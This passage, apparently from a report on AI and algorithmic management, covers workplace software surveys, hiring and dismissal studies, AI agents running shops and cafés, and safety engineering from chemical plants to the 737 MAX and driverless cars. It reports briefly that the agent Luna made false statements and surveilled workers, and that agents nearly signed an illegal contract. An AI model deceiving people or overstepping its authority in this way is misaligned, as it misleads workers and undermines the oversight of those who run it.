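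| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The four European countries were close together, from 76% in Italy to 81% in France. The number of tools each firm had varied more between countries. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the 15, while most Japanese firms that used any had just one. Across all the countries, firms were less likely to have software for sanctioning poor performance (14%) than for rewarding good performance (23%).

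Among managers who used the tools, 60% said that the quality of their decisions had improved, and they credited better information, greater speed and more freedom to decide. The survey did not measure whether the decisions turned out better. American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or an increase. Nearly two-thirds of users had at least one concern. According to OECD figures, 28% thought it unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, 27% could not follow the software's logic, and 27% saw too little protection for workers' physical and mental health.

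Other surveys give wildly different totals. De Micheli and colleagues compare four from 2024:

| Survey | Whom it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European Working Conditions Survey | Workers in the EU | 42.3% affected |
| Eurobarometer | Workers in the EU | 51.3% affected |
| ESENER | Workplaces in the EU | 14.5% use it |
| OECD | Firms in four EU countries | 79% use it |

Counting workers instead of firms explains part of the gap. If nine firms have 10 workers each, one firm has 200, and only the large firm uses the software, then 10% of firms use it, but it may affect 200 of the 290 workers, or 69%. In ESENER, large companies were also more likely to use such systems, at 28% compared with 13% of the smallest.

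Much of the remaining difference comes from wording. Interviewers for the working conditions survey asked workers whether "a computer programme" monitored their performance, while those for ESENER asked firms about "machines, systems or computers". The OECD counted any software that even partly automated one of its 15 tasks, including a simple record of working hours, and left out the smallest firms. In Germany the ESENER figure is 16.5% and the OECD figure is 78%. Country rankings also differ, with Danish workers reporting the highest exposure in the EU in one survey and below-average exposure in another.

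None of these totals measures how many people work under software that can penalise them. The 14% of firms with a sanctioning tool is a better guide to that number than the 79% or the 42.3%. Platform workers are far more exposed. CEC European Managers' *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (2026) summarises a survey in which three-quarters of platform workers reported constant time tracking and over 70% worked under points or ratings.

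### Hiring by test score

Researchers have studied hiring more closely than any other management task, because they can follow the people a firm takes on. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined 15 firms that recruited for the same kind of simple service job, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The median worker left after 99 days, which was expensive because the firms paid for weeks of training.

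The firms introduced an online test with questions on technical skills, personality, reasoning and situations at work. An algorithm trained on earlier workers' performance rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could still hire whomever they preferred. Because the firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, the researchers could compare hiring with and without it. After adjusting for differences between sites and over time, they found that people hired with the test stayed in the job about 25% longer.

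They then looked at exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. The more exceptions managers made, the sooner their hires left. People hired by a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average stayed for about 6% less time than an average manager's hires. Exceptions based on something the test had missed should have had the opposite effect, so most of these managers evidently thought they had found a "broken leg" (Meehl's name for a fact that justifies ignoring a formula) when they had not.

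Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have overridden the test. But the pattern persisted when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs. They also examined applicants whom a manager had passed over one month and hired later. Among these, green and yellow applicants who had lost out to a red one stayed roughly 14% and 12% longer, respectively, than the red applicants hired ahead of them. Green applicants who had lost out to a yellow one stayed only 4% longer, a difference that could be chance.

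Records of output per hour, available for about a quarter of the hires, gave no evidence that faster work justified the exceptions. But the result has limits, because the recruiters generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes, and the work was simple and individual. Hoffman and colleagues cite other research in which managers' discretion proved valuable in a high-skilled service profession.

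### Hiring by AI interview

A test score gives the recruiter more information, but a person still conducts the interview. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested what happens when software conducts it instead. They worked with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the main comparison, between the human and AI groups, included 53,660 applicants.

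The AI used the same interview guide as the recruiters, told applicants it was an AI and asked follow-up questions. A human recruiter then reviewed the interview and the applicant's test results and decided whether to make an offer, so the experiment automated information gathering but not the hiring decision.

Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. The company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse.

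Among people who accepted offers, those the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to be employed after a month. If the AI had raised the offer rate simply by making weak applicants look better, more of those who accepted should have dropped out. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in the revised *Voice AI in Firms*, add that the hired workers were no less productive. They attribute the gain to consistency, because the AI covered the interview guide more evenly than many separate recruiters did, so the information the decision-maker received was less noisy. Tucker's equation predicts this kind of improvement whenever inconsistency is removed.

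The AI had technical problems in 7% of interviews, and 5% of applicants ended the conversation because they did not want to talk to a machine. Still, 78% of applicants given a choice picked the AI. Reports of gender discrimination were less common in the AI group, at 3.3% against 6.0%. One month is a short time to judge a hire. Jabarian also accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, he says current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured jobs best.

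*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in hiring for junior technical jobs. Some recruiters chose finalists using CVs alone, while others also had a report from an AI interview. Hiring managers then interviewed all the finalists without knowing which group each came from. In the first experiment, 46% of the finalists chosen with the report passed, compared with 29% of the others. The second experiment found a similar gap of 20 points, but its margin of error included zero. Two of the researchers also work for the company that sells the AI interview.

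The report helped partly by exposing exaggerated claims. In the second experiment, about 21% of applicants who completed the interview had claimed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. A human expert who checked 60 recordings agreed with the AI on 96% of such ratings. But the interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and about three-quarters of the people invited never finished it. A firm that saves its recruiters' time by taking up more of the applicants' time may lose good people who have other options.

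All these studies can follow only people whom employers hired or at least interviewed, so wrongful rejections are almost invisible. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites a survey in which 88% of executives agreed that qualified candidates are screened out because their CVs do not match the job description exactly. Newer systems also add an element of chance, whereas an older formula would treat the same CV the same way every time. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) tested screening in which an agent for the applicant talks to an agent for the employer, and some of the CVs it selected were not selected again when the researchers repeated the procedure. The CVs were artificial, so the experiment cannot show whether the selections were good.

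### Dismissal by software

In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the US National Labor Relations Board to defend the dismissal of a warehouse worker in Baltimore. The worker said that Amazon had punished him for activity that labour law protects. According to the letter, which Colin Lecher published in The Verge in 2019, Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon had dismissed hundreds of people at that site for low productivity in about a year. When the letter became public, the company denied that software dismissed anyone automatically. It said that supervisors could override the system and that workers received coaching first.

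Both accounts could be accurate, since a supervisor may have the power to stop a dismissal but hardly ever use it. Amazon also had reason to stress to the labour board that a neutral system had treated the worker like everyone else, and to the press that people were in charge. To tell the two accounts apart, one would need to know how often supervisors cancelled dismissals that the system had generated, and why.

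Dutch courts faced a similar question when several drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam for closing their accounts over alleged fraud. EU data protection law restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are made by software alone, but Uber said specialist staff had reviewed the evidence. The district court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed in 2023 because Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the district court had already found that software alone docked drivers' pay. The appeal court extended that finding to profiles that influenced which drivers got work.

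As in the SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, the appeal judges in the Uber cases looked at what people did with the output rather than at their job titles. Correction can be slow. The drivers won about two years after losing in the lower court, and they had no access to the disputed work until then.

In August 2026, a San Francisco shop dismissed an employee in what newspapers described as the first firing by an AI boss. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety by letting AI agents run real businesses, had put an agent called Luna in charge of the shop, Andon Market. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that somebody first had to remind Luna of the policy it had written. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, adds that Luna gave repeated warnings and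 then recommended the dismissal, which people reviewed and carried out.

The delegation level was therefore "acts after approval", despite the headlines. The case was also easy to review, because anybody could check the arrival times. A fraud accusation based on patterns in thousands of trips is much harder for a reviewer to test, and harder still for the driver to rebut.

### AI agents in charge of a shop

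Running a business combines all these tasks with pricing, buying and dealing with the unexpected. Andon Labs first tested this in a simulation, Vending-Bench, in which a language model manages a vending machine over many simulated months. The software company IntuitionLabs reports that leading models of 2025 earned thousands of dollars on average, compared with $844 for the one person who served as the human baseline. But every model broke down in some runs, for instance by losing track of deliveries.

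The real shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) did worse and lost money. Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of the AI model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It found unusual suppliers quickly and refused orders for dangerous goods. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of drinks that cost $15 online, it only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes below cost, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and gave staff a 25% discount although nearly all its customers were staff. It agreed to abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days.

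Anthropic still thought AI middle managers could plausibly arrive soon, because better tools and stronger models could fix many of these failures. The second phase partly supported this view. With newer models and records of what each item had cost, the shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

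The company also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, which set targets and had to approve financial decisions, but this helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared its blind spots, which is an example of correlated error within a single firm. The two agents also nearly signed a contract to buy onions at a later date for a fixed price, a type of contract US law has banned since 1958. They stopped only because a human colleague objected.

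In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to ordinary premises with human staff. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. When a café in Stockholm needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the CVs, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. At the San Francisco shop, the two full-time workers are formally employees of Andon Labs with guaranteed pay, so they cannot lose wages because of the agent's mistakes.

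Google's Gemini, under the name Mona, manages the Stockholm café. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes that no dish used, and on some days it bought too much bread or none. In its first weeks the café took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget.

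Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the agent's limited context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. The agent loses track of earlier orders when they drop out of this window. But in the original Vending-Bench paper, Backlund and Petersson (2025) found no clear link between collapses and a full context window, so memory is probably only part of the problem.

The early losses, which start-up costs could have explained, continued. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that model fees matched or exceeded the takings on many days. The San Francisco shop had no customers and was also losing money fast, according to an SFGate report relayed in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An entry in a database of AI incidents, OECD's *AI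 Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), records that Luna made false statements about the shop, watched its employees and mistakenly tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan. Software wrote that summary, so it deserves some caution.

These trials were small, and nobody ran a comparison café with a human manager and the same budget on the same street. Many new cafés run by people also fail. The mistakes with gloves and bread are therefore better evidence of how well the AI managed than the café's financial results, since a competent manager would rarely make such mistakes, whatever the demand for coffee.

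### The dispute over executive judgement

The economist Peter Klein argues in Baylor University's *AI and Human Judgment* (2026) that AI systems will not become executives, however much they improve. He draws on Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which distinguishes risk, where a manager can calculate probabilities as an insurer does, from genuine uncertainty, where there is no basis for calculating them, such as whether people will want a product that does not exist yet. Klein also separates derived judgement, which is deciding within goals and limits that others have set, from original judgement, which is setting the goals and accepting responsibility for the outcome. He argues that AI excels at derived judgement but cannot exercise original judgement.

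Andrew Likierman, a former dean of London Business School, reaches a similar view in the school's *Good news for humans*. He defines judgement as a combination of knowledge, experience and personal qualities, and lists what machines lack, including consciousness, empathy, conscience and a sense of context. He grants that machines are faster, more consistent and never bored or greedy. But he thinks senior managers mostly face unprecedented situations with too little data, where the human qualities matter.

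Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, set aside what judgement is and compare costs. In simplified notation, their model gives a task to the AI when

F/n + c + λR_A < w + λR_H.

F is the fixed cost of developing the system and n is the number of times the firm uses it, so F/n is the fixed cost per use. c is the cost of running the system once, and w is the cost of having a person do the same task. R_A and R_H are the risks of using the AI and the person, and λ is the weight the firm puts on risk. The AI's risks include unreliability, breaches of rules and damage to reputation, while the person's include errors, absence and resignation.

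Suppose a chain of 1,000 shops needs a weekly rota for each shop, or 52,000 rotas a year. A system that costs €520,000 a year to develop and maintain then costs €10 per rota. If each run costs €2 and the weighted risk is €8, the total is €20. If a manager does the work instead, each rota takes €60 of the manager's time and carries €5 of risk, for a total of €65, so the chain should automate. A single shop should not buy the same system alone, because it would pay €10,000 per rota for development and maintenance.

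In the basic model, the cheapest candidate gets the whole task because sharing it gains nothing. The model also gives conditions under which firms would remove layers of middle managers. Banerjee and colleagues present these as results of their assumptions, not as forecasts. One key assumption is that making an AI more capable costs no more, at the margin, than making a person more skilled.

Neither side's view fits all the evidence. Klein's claim about derived judgement fits the hiring studies, where a test did better than managers who overrode it, but it fits the shops badly. Andon Labs had set the goal of a profitable business, and the agents failed at the routine ordering and pricing that should have suited them. They also made some choices that look like original judgement on a small scale, such as what kind of shop to run. Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too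 Many Candles* (2026) reports that Luna picked the products and the prices. It picked them badly, but a lack of memory and practice explains that at least as well as a lack of consciousness does.

Likierman's list has a similar weakness, because a definition of judgement cannot show whether a system judges well. That depends on the system's results. A machine may have no empathy and still make better decisions about whom to hire, and the applicants in the Philippines reported less discrimination from it.

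The cost model works better for the café, where low sales spread the running costs over too few customers, but its risk term is hard to estimate. If a wrong branch closure costs a firm €2 million and the AI's error rate is one percentage point higher than the executives', each decision adds €20,000 in expected losses, which could easily exceed any saving on salaries. By the rule of three, the firm would need about 300 closures without a mistake to show that the AI's error rate is below 1%. For a firm that closes about ten branches a year, that would take about 30 years, and both the market and the software would change in that time.

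So for rare decisions nobody can supply the number the formula needs, which is close to what Knight meant by uncertainty. But ten closures a year are also too few to show that an executive judges them well. Confidence doesn't show it either, since the managers who overrode the hiring test were confident too. The case for keeping such decisions with people therefore rests less on their proven skill than on accountability, since a person can explain the decision, answer for it and lose a job over it. Klein makes that point as well, and it would hold even if AI came to predict better than any executive.

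Splitting a task between AI and people can also settle part of the dispute. The Philippine experiment succeeded with the AI asking the questions and a person making the decision based on the answers. A model that compared the cost of hiring as a single task would have left out that arrangement.

### What a manager can take back

Software can often set prices, order supplies and draw up rotas without human approval, provided that the firm caps what it can spend or change at once. A manager can correct a wrong price within seconds, which limits the loss to what has already sold. Ordering too many gloves wastes a little money and storage space. A firm can easily correct a bad rota a week ahead, but by the morning of the shift a worker may already have paid for childcare or missed a medical appointment. The cap is needed because a pricing error that is trivial in one shop may be serious if the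 software repeats it in 1,000 shops overnight.

A court can order a firm to take back a worker it wrongly dismissed, but by then she may have missed rent, lost her health insurance or taken a worse job, and colleagues may still believe the accusation. Closing a branch is harder to undo. The lease goes to someone else, experienced staff find other jobs and customers form new habits, so a firm that wants to reopen has to build a new business.

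Firms can postpone the final step in most of these cases. Suppose software flags workers for dismissal and 5% of the flags are wrong. If a wrongful dismissal does €40,000 of harm, a review that catches every mistake is worth 0.05 × €40,000 = €2,000 per flagged worker. Suspending a worker on full pay for two weeks while someone hears her side might cost €1,500, so the firm should wait. A firm considering a closure can shorten opening hours or sublet part of the space for a few months before giving up the lease.

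The calculation changes if the firm counts only its own losses. Most of the €40,000 falls on the worker. If the employer expects to bear just €10,000 of it, the review is worth only €500 to the employer, and immediate dismissal looks cheaper. Legislators have begun to address this gap between the employer's loss and the total loss, for instance in the EU's rules on platform work and California's SB 947.

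## Factories, vehicles and aircraft

A mistake by software that runs a machine can break equipment or kill people within seconds. Engineers faced this problem long before machine learning. They mostly assume that any controller will sometimes fail, and they add separate safeguards to limit the damage. How well this works depends on the machine, because operators can shut down most chemical processes but a pilot can't switch off an aircraft in flight.

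### What a mistake costs in a factory

Planning software forecasts orders, stock and breakdowns, and its errors usually cost only money. Suppose a model gives a pump a 10% chance of failing this month. A needless overhaul costs €3,000, and an unexpected failure costs €60,000 more than a planned repair. An overhaul is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 3,000 / 63,000, or about 5%, so the factory should overhaul the pump. If the forecast is wrong, a spare pump can often keep the line running, but the same forecast needs much more care if the pump cools a reactor.

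Visual inspection uses a camera and a model to detect defects. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 brake parts a day, 100 of them cracked, and the model catches 98% of the cracked parts and wrongly rejects 1% of the sound ones. It rejects 98 cracked parts and 999 sound ones. A worker can recheck these 1,097 parts and recover most of the sound ones. Nobody rechecks the two cracked parts that passed, and a garage will fit them to cars, so an error rate that a biscuit factory could ignore is dangerous here.

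A dirty lens or a new lamp can also cause correlated errors, making the model miss most cracks for a whole shift. The factory can guard against this by regularly sending parts with known cracks past the camera.

In direct control, a program opens valves or moves a robot arm, and the physical effect begins before anybody has checked the decision.

### A chemical plant run by a learned controller

One of the longest-running examples of direct control is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, at a plant formerly owned by JSR and now owned by ENEOS Materials. The plant makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by separating it from other hydrocarbons. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the automation supplier Yokogawa, explains that the process runs continuously and that changes in temperature, feed and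 heat affect quality and energy use. Conventional controllers, which correct a valve according to how far a measurement is from its target, had not worked well, and staff had to adjust valves by hand.

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed a reinforcement-learning program for such tasks. Like KataGo, such programs learn by trial and error, and engineers usually run the early trials in a simulator.

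The program first ran the column for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, according to Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant*. Yokogawa (2022) relayed comments from the plant that operators had less to do. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the program after it controlled the column for almost a year in a field test. The product met the standard for shipment, and Yokogawa reported that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were 40% lower than under manual control. The program has stayed in routine use, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*.

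All these figures come from the companies involved, and they compare the program with manual operation of one column, not with the best conventional controller an engineer could have built. They provide little evidence about rare accidents. Even if a year passed without a serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as three a year by the rule of three. The column's record is good evidence that the program saves energy, but the plant's safety depends on the equipment around it.

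In late 2025 Yokogawa announced a larger deployment, in which Aramco, the Saudi oil company, was running several such controllers together to manage the removal of acid gases at its Fadhili gas plant. The early results, again reported by the supplier, were savings of 10% to 15% in steam and in amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases.

### Limiting the damage

A plant can have an independent safety function, which does nothing except stop the process when a measurement passes a limit. For a reactor, this might be a separate thermometer, a simple circuit and a valve that cuts off the fuel. If the controller lets the reactor overheat once in ten years, and the safety function fails one time in 1,000, an accident happens about once in 10,000 years. The controller can be complicated and poorly understood, because the safety function doesn't depend on how the controller works.

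The calculation holds only if the controller and the safety function fail independently. Suppose both use the same thermometer, and a faulty reading from it causes 5% of the controller's failures. In those cases the safety function fails too, so accidents now happen about once in 200 years, although each device is as reliable as before.

Stopping a machine abruptly can be expensive or dangerous, so engineers may instead have a simple controller take over. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes this arrangement. A complex controller runs the machine most of the time. Engineers work out the conditions from which a simple, thoroughly checked controller can still bring the machine back to safety, and a monitor switches to it before the machine leaves those conditions.

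For example, a tank holds 5,000 litres and fills at 20 litres a second, and its valve takes ten seconds to close. As many as 200 litres may flow in while the valve closes, and 20 more if the monitor checks the level once a second. The simple controller must therefore take over at 4,780 litres. The learned controller can operate without restriction below that level, but the plant cannot use the last 220 litres, about 4% of the tank.

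Designers can also put hard limits on a learned controller's commands. In 2018 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind described a system that controlled cooling in data centres. Every five minutes, it predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and chose the best one that met its safety constraints. The local control system then checked that action against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could take over at any time, and the plant would fall back on its ordinary rules. The operators also kept the AI within a narrow range, giving up some possible savings. Energy savings still averaged about 30%.

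All these methods need a safe state that the machine can reach in time. A fuel valve can close and a data centre can go back to its old cooling rules, but an aircraft has no such state until it lands.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, grades a safety function by how rarely it fails dangerously. The grades are called safety integrity levels, or SILs.

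| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for rare demands | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A poor controller can undermine a good safety function by relying on it too often. If the reactor overheats every month instead of once in ten years, a shutdown that fails one time in 1,000 would allow an accident about every 83 years. Engineers would also have to assess the shutdown by the stricter hourly figures, because demands count as rare only if they come no more than once a year.

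Learned systems fit these levels badly when they are part of the safety function, such as a camera that must stop a robot when a person comes near. The standard distinguishes random hardware faults, which have measurable rates, from systematic faults, which are design mistakes. Software has only systematic faults. To prevent them, the standard requires engineers to specify what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code and test it. But nobody can fully specify what a person looks like from every angle and in any clothing, and a reviewer can't trace a failure to detect someone to a line of code.

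Testing doesn't supply the missing evidence. To support a claim of fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the threshold for SIL 2, a manufacturer would need about three million hours of operation without one, or 340 years for one machine. A hundred machines could do it in three and a half years if nobody updated the model during that time. IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

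Standards bodies are trying to accommodate such systems. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts AI by how far existing safety methods apply to it and how directly it affects safety. A simple model that engineers can fully analyse may go through the ordinary process. For models they can't analyse, the report discusses monitoring by conventional software and fallback functions like those above. The same committees have been drafting ISO/IEC TS 22440 to turn this into requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. These documents give engineers a common way to argue that a system is safe, but its failure rate still has to be measured.

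CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, led by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and power grids. The risks it lists include models that drift away from the real process over time and AI that bypasses safety procedures. The guidance recommends that operators understand the AI, decide whether they need it at all, assign responsibility for it, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. It also advises against letting large language models make safety decisions.

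The guidance is voluntary, and its call for human oversight needs careful interpretation. An engineer has no time to oversee a valve during a fault that develops in one second, but she can take responsibility for the valve's limits by checking them beforehand.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes that killed 346 people show the danger of automatic control with neither an independent check nor a tight limit. The software used fixed rules and no machine learning. This account follows the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee (2019), the Ethiopian investigation, and a 2020 report by the US House transport committee.

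Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, placed further forward than on earlier 737s. When the aircraft was at a steep angle to the airflow (a high angle of attack), the engines tended to push the nose up. Boeing added a program called MCAS to lower the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The original design could turn the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees and needed signals from both an angle-of-attack sensor and an acceleration sensor. After flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could turn the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees based on a single angle-of-attack sensor. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS did not compare their readings.

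In October 2018, mechanics at the airline Lion Air fitted a second-hand left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, cut the power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely in Jakarta. The crew's written report left out much of this, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

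On that flight, a false stall warning shook the captain's control column from take-off, and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and heights. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS, which the pilots' manual had not mentioned, activated and lowered the nose. The captain raised it with a switch on the control column, but five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS started again. This happened more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea about 11 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died.

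After the crash, Boeing told pilots that they could stop such movements by cutting power to the motor. In March 2019, the left sensor's reading on an Ethiopian Airlines flight jumped to about 75 degrees, while the right sensor showed about 15. MCAS lowered the nose, and the crew cut the power as advised. By then, the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the stabiliser with the hand wheel. They switched the motor back on, MCAS lowered the nose again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off with 157 people on board.

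Boeing had relied on the pilots as the safeguard. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to an unexpected MCAS movement within four seconds. According to the House committee, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". A Lion Air crew did save the aircraft the night before the crash, but they had a third pilot who could work on the problem while the other two flew. Investigators also found faults in maintenance, in training and in how the crews of the two crashed aircraft responded. These faults do not excuse the design, because a safeguard that works only for exceptional crews will fail when many ordinary crews have to rely on it.

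The redesign, which US regulators approved in November 2020, made three changes. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches itself off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once for each high reading. It can never move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column. Engineers could have included all three in the original, because a disagreement between sensors is easy to detect and MCAS can be off for the rest of a flight without much danger.

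### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time an automated test car had killed a pedestrian. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

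| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and "other" |
| 1.5 | She was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around what it took for a still object |
| 1.2 | The software recognised a bicycle on a collision course and began a one-second pause |
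| 0.2 | The car began to slow down and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 | The safety driver took the wheel |

The car was travelling at about 40 miles per hour (64 km/h). *Blind Spot* explains that the software discarded the record of where she had been each time it changed its classification of her, so it didn't work out that she was moving into the car's path. Smart Cities Dive highlights that the software also had no provision for people crossing away from a marked crossing.

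Uber had added the one-second pause because its system was prone to braking hard for no good reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to act. It reduced false positives but slowed the system's response to real emergencies, in which Uber relied on the driver to intervene. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the encounter for the investigators, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

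The safety driver was watching a video on her phone. According to the NTSB, she had been driving for about 19 minutes and had looked away from the road for roughly a third of the trip. The investigators named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit had no formal safety plan. Uber told the investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

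### When a person can't take over in time

A short calculation shows why the alert in Tempe was useless. Let v be a car's speed, a the deceleration when it brakes, and t the time a person needs to look up, understand the situation and press the pedal. The car travels v × t before the brakes work and another v² / 2a while it stops. Dividing the total distance by v gives the warning time the person needs:

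warning time ≥ t + v / 2a.

At 40 miles per hour (17.9 metres per second), with hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, v / 2a is about 1.3 seconds. A driver who is already watching and takes 1.5 seconds to react therefore needs 2.8 seconds of warning. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reviewed experiments on drivers taking over from automation and found an average reaction time of about three seconds, which raises the total to 4.3 seconds. The Tempe alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, so even a perfectly alert person could not have stopped the car in response to it.

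If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as it detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit Herzberg at about 10 miles per hour instead of nearly 40. People usually survive impacts at 10 miles per hour. The pause meant to give the driver a chance to intervene used up almost all the time left for braking.

The safety driver could have prevented the crash by watching the road throughout, because she might then have seen Herzberg well before the software understood what it was seeing. The investigators thought that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time. But that is continuous supervision, which is much more demanding than answering an alarm. In its account of driver assistance systems, which people must supervise at all times, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that the monotony wears down attention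 and that many drivers trust the technology too much. (Automation bias has the same effect in offices.)

A person on the loop is useful only if she has time to notice an error, understand it and act before it is too late to correct. An operator watching a slow chemical process may have an hour, while a car driver has seconds. Tight coupling can shorten the time available in any system. When there is too little time, designers have to build the correction into the machine, and people can contribute only by setting its limits beforehand and reviewing the results.

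### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Driverless taxis have no safety driver. They operate at Level 4, meaning that the car does all the driving within set conditions, such as certain streets and kinds of weather. Remote staff can give it information, but nobody on board can take over, so the car must reach a safe state on its own, and stopping isn't always safe. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise ended its driverless service that month.

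Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made the most useful independent comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They could calculate rates only for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, because other companies don't publish their mileage in enough detail. They compared Waymo's driverless cars with all drivers in the same urban areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways.

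Companies must report trivial bumps that no ordinary driver would report to the police. The researchers therefore read each crash description and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported. Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers more miles and uses different benchmarks, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

| Source and type of crash | Driverless miles | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
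|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, police-reportable | about 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60% to 75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, with non-fatal injury | about 50 million | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68% to 89%) |
| Waymo, any injury | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
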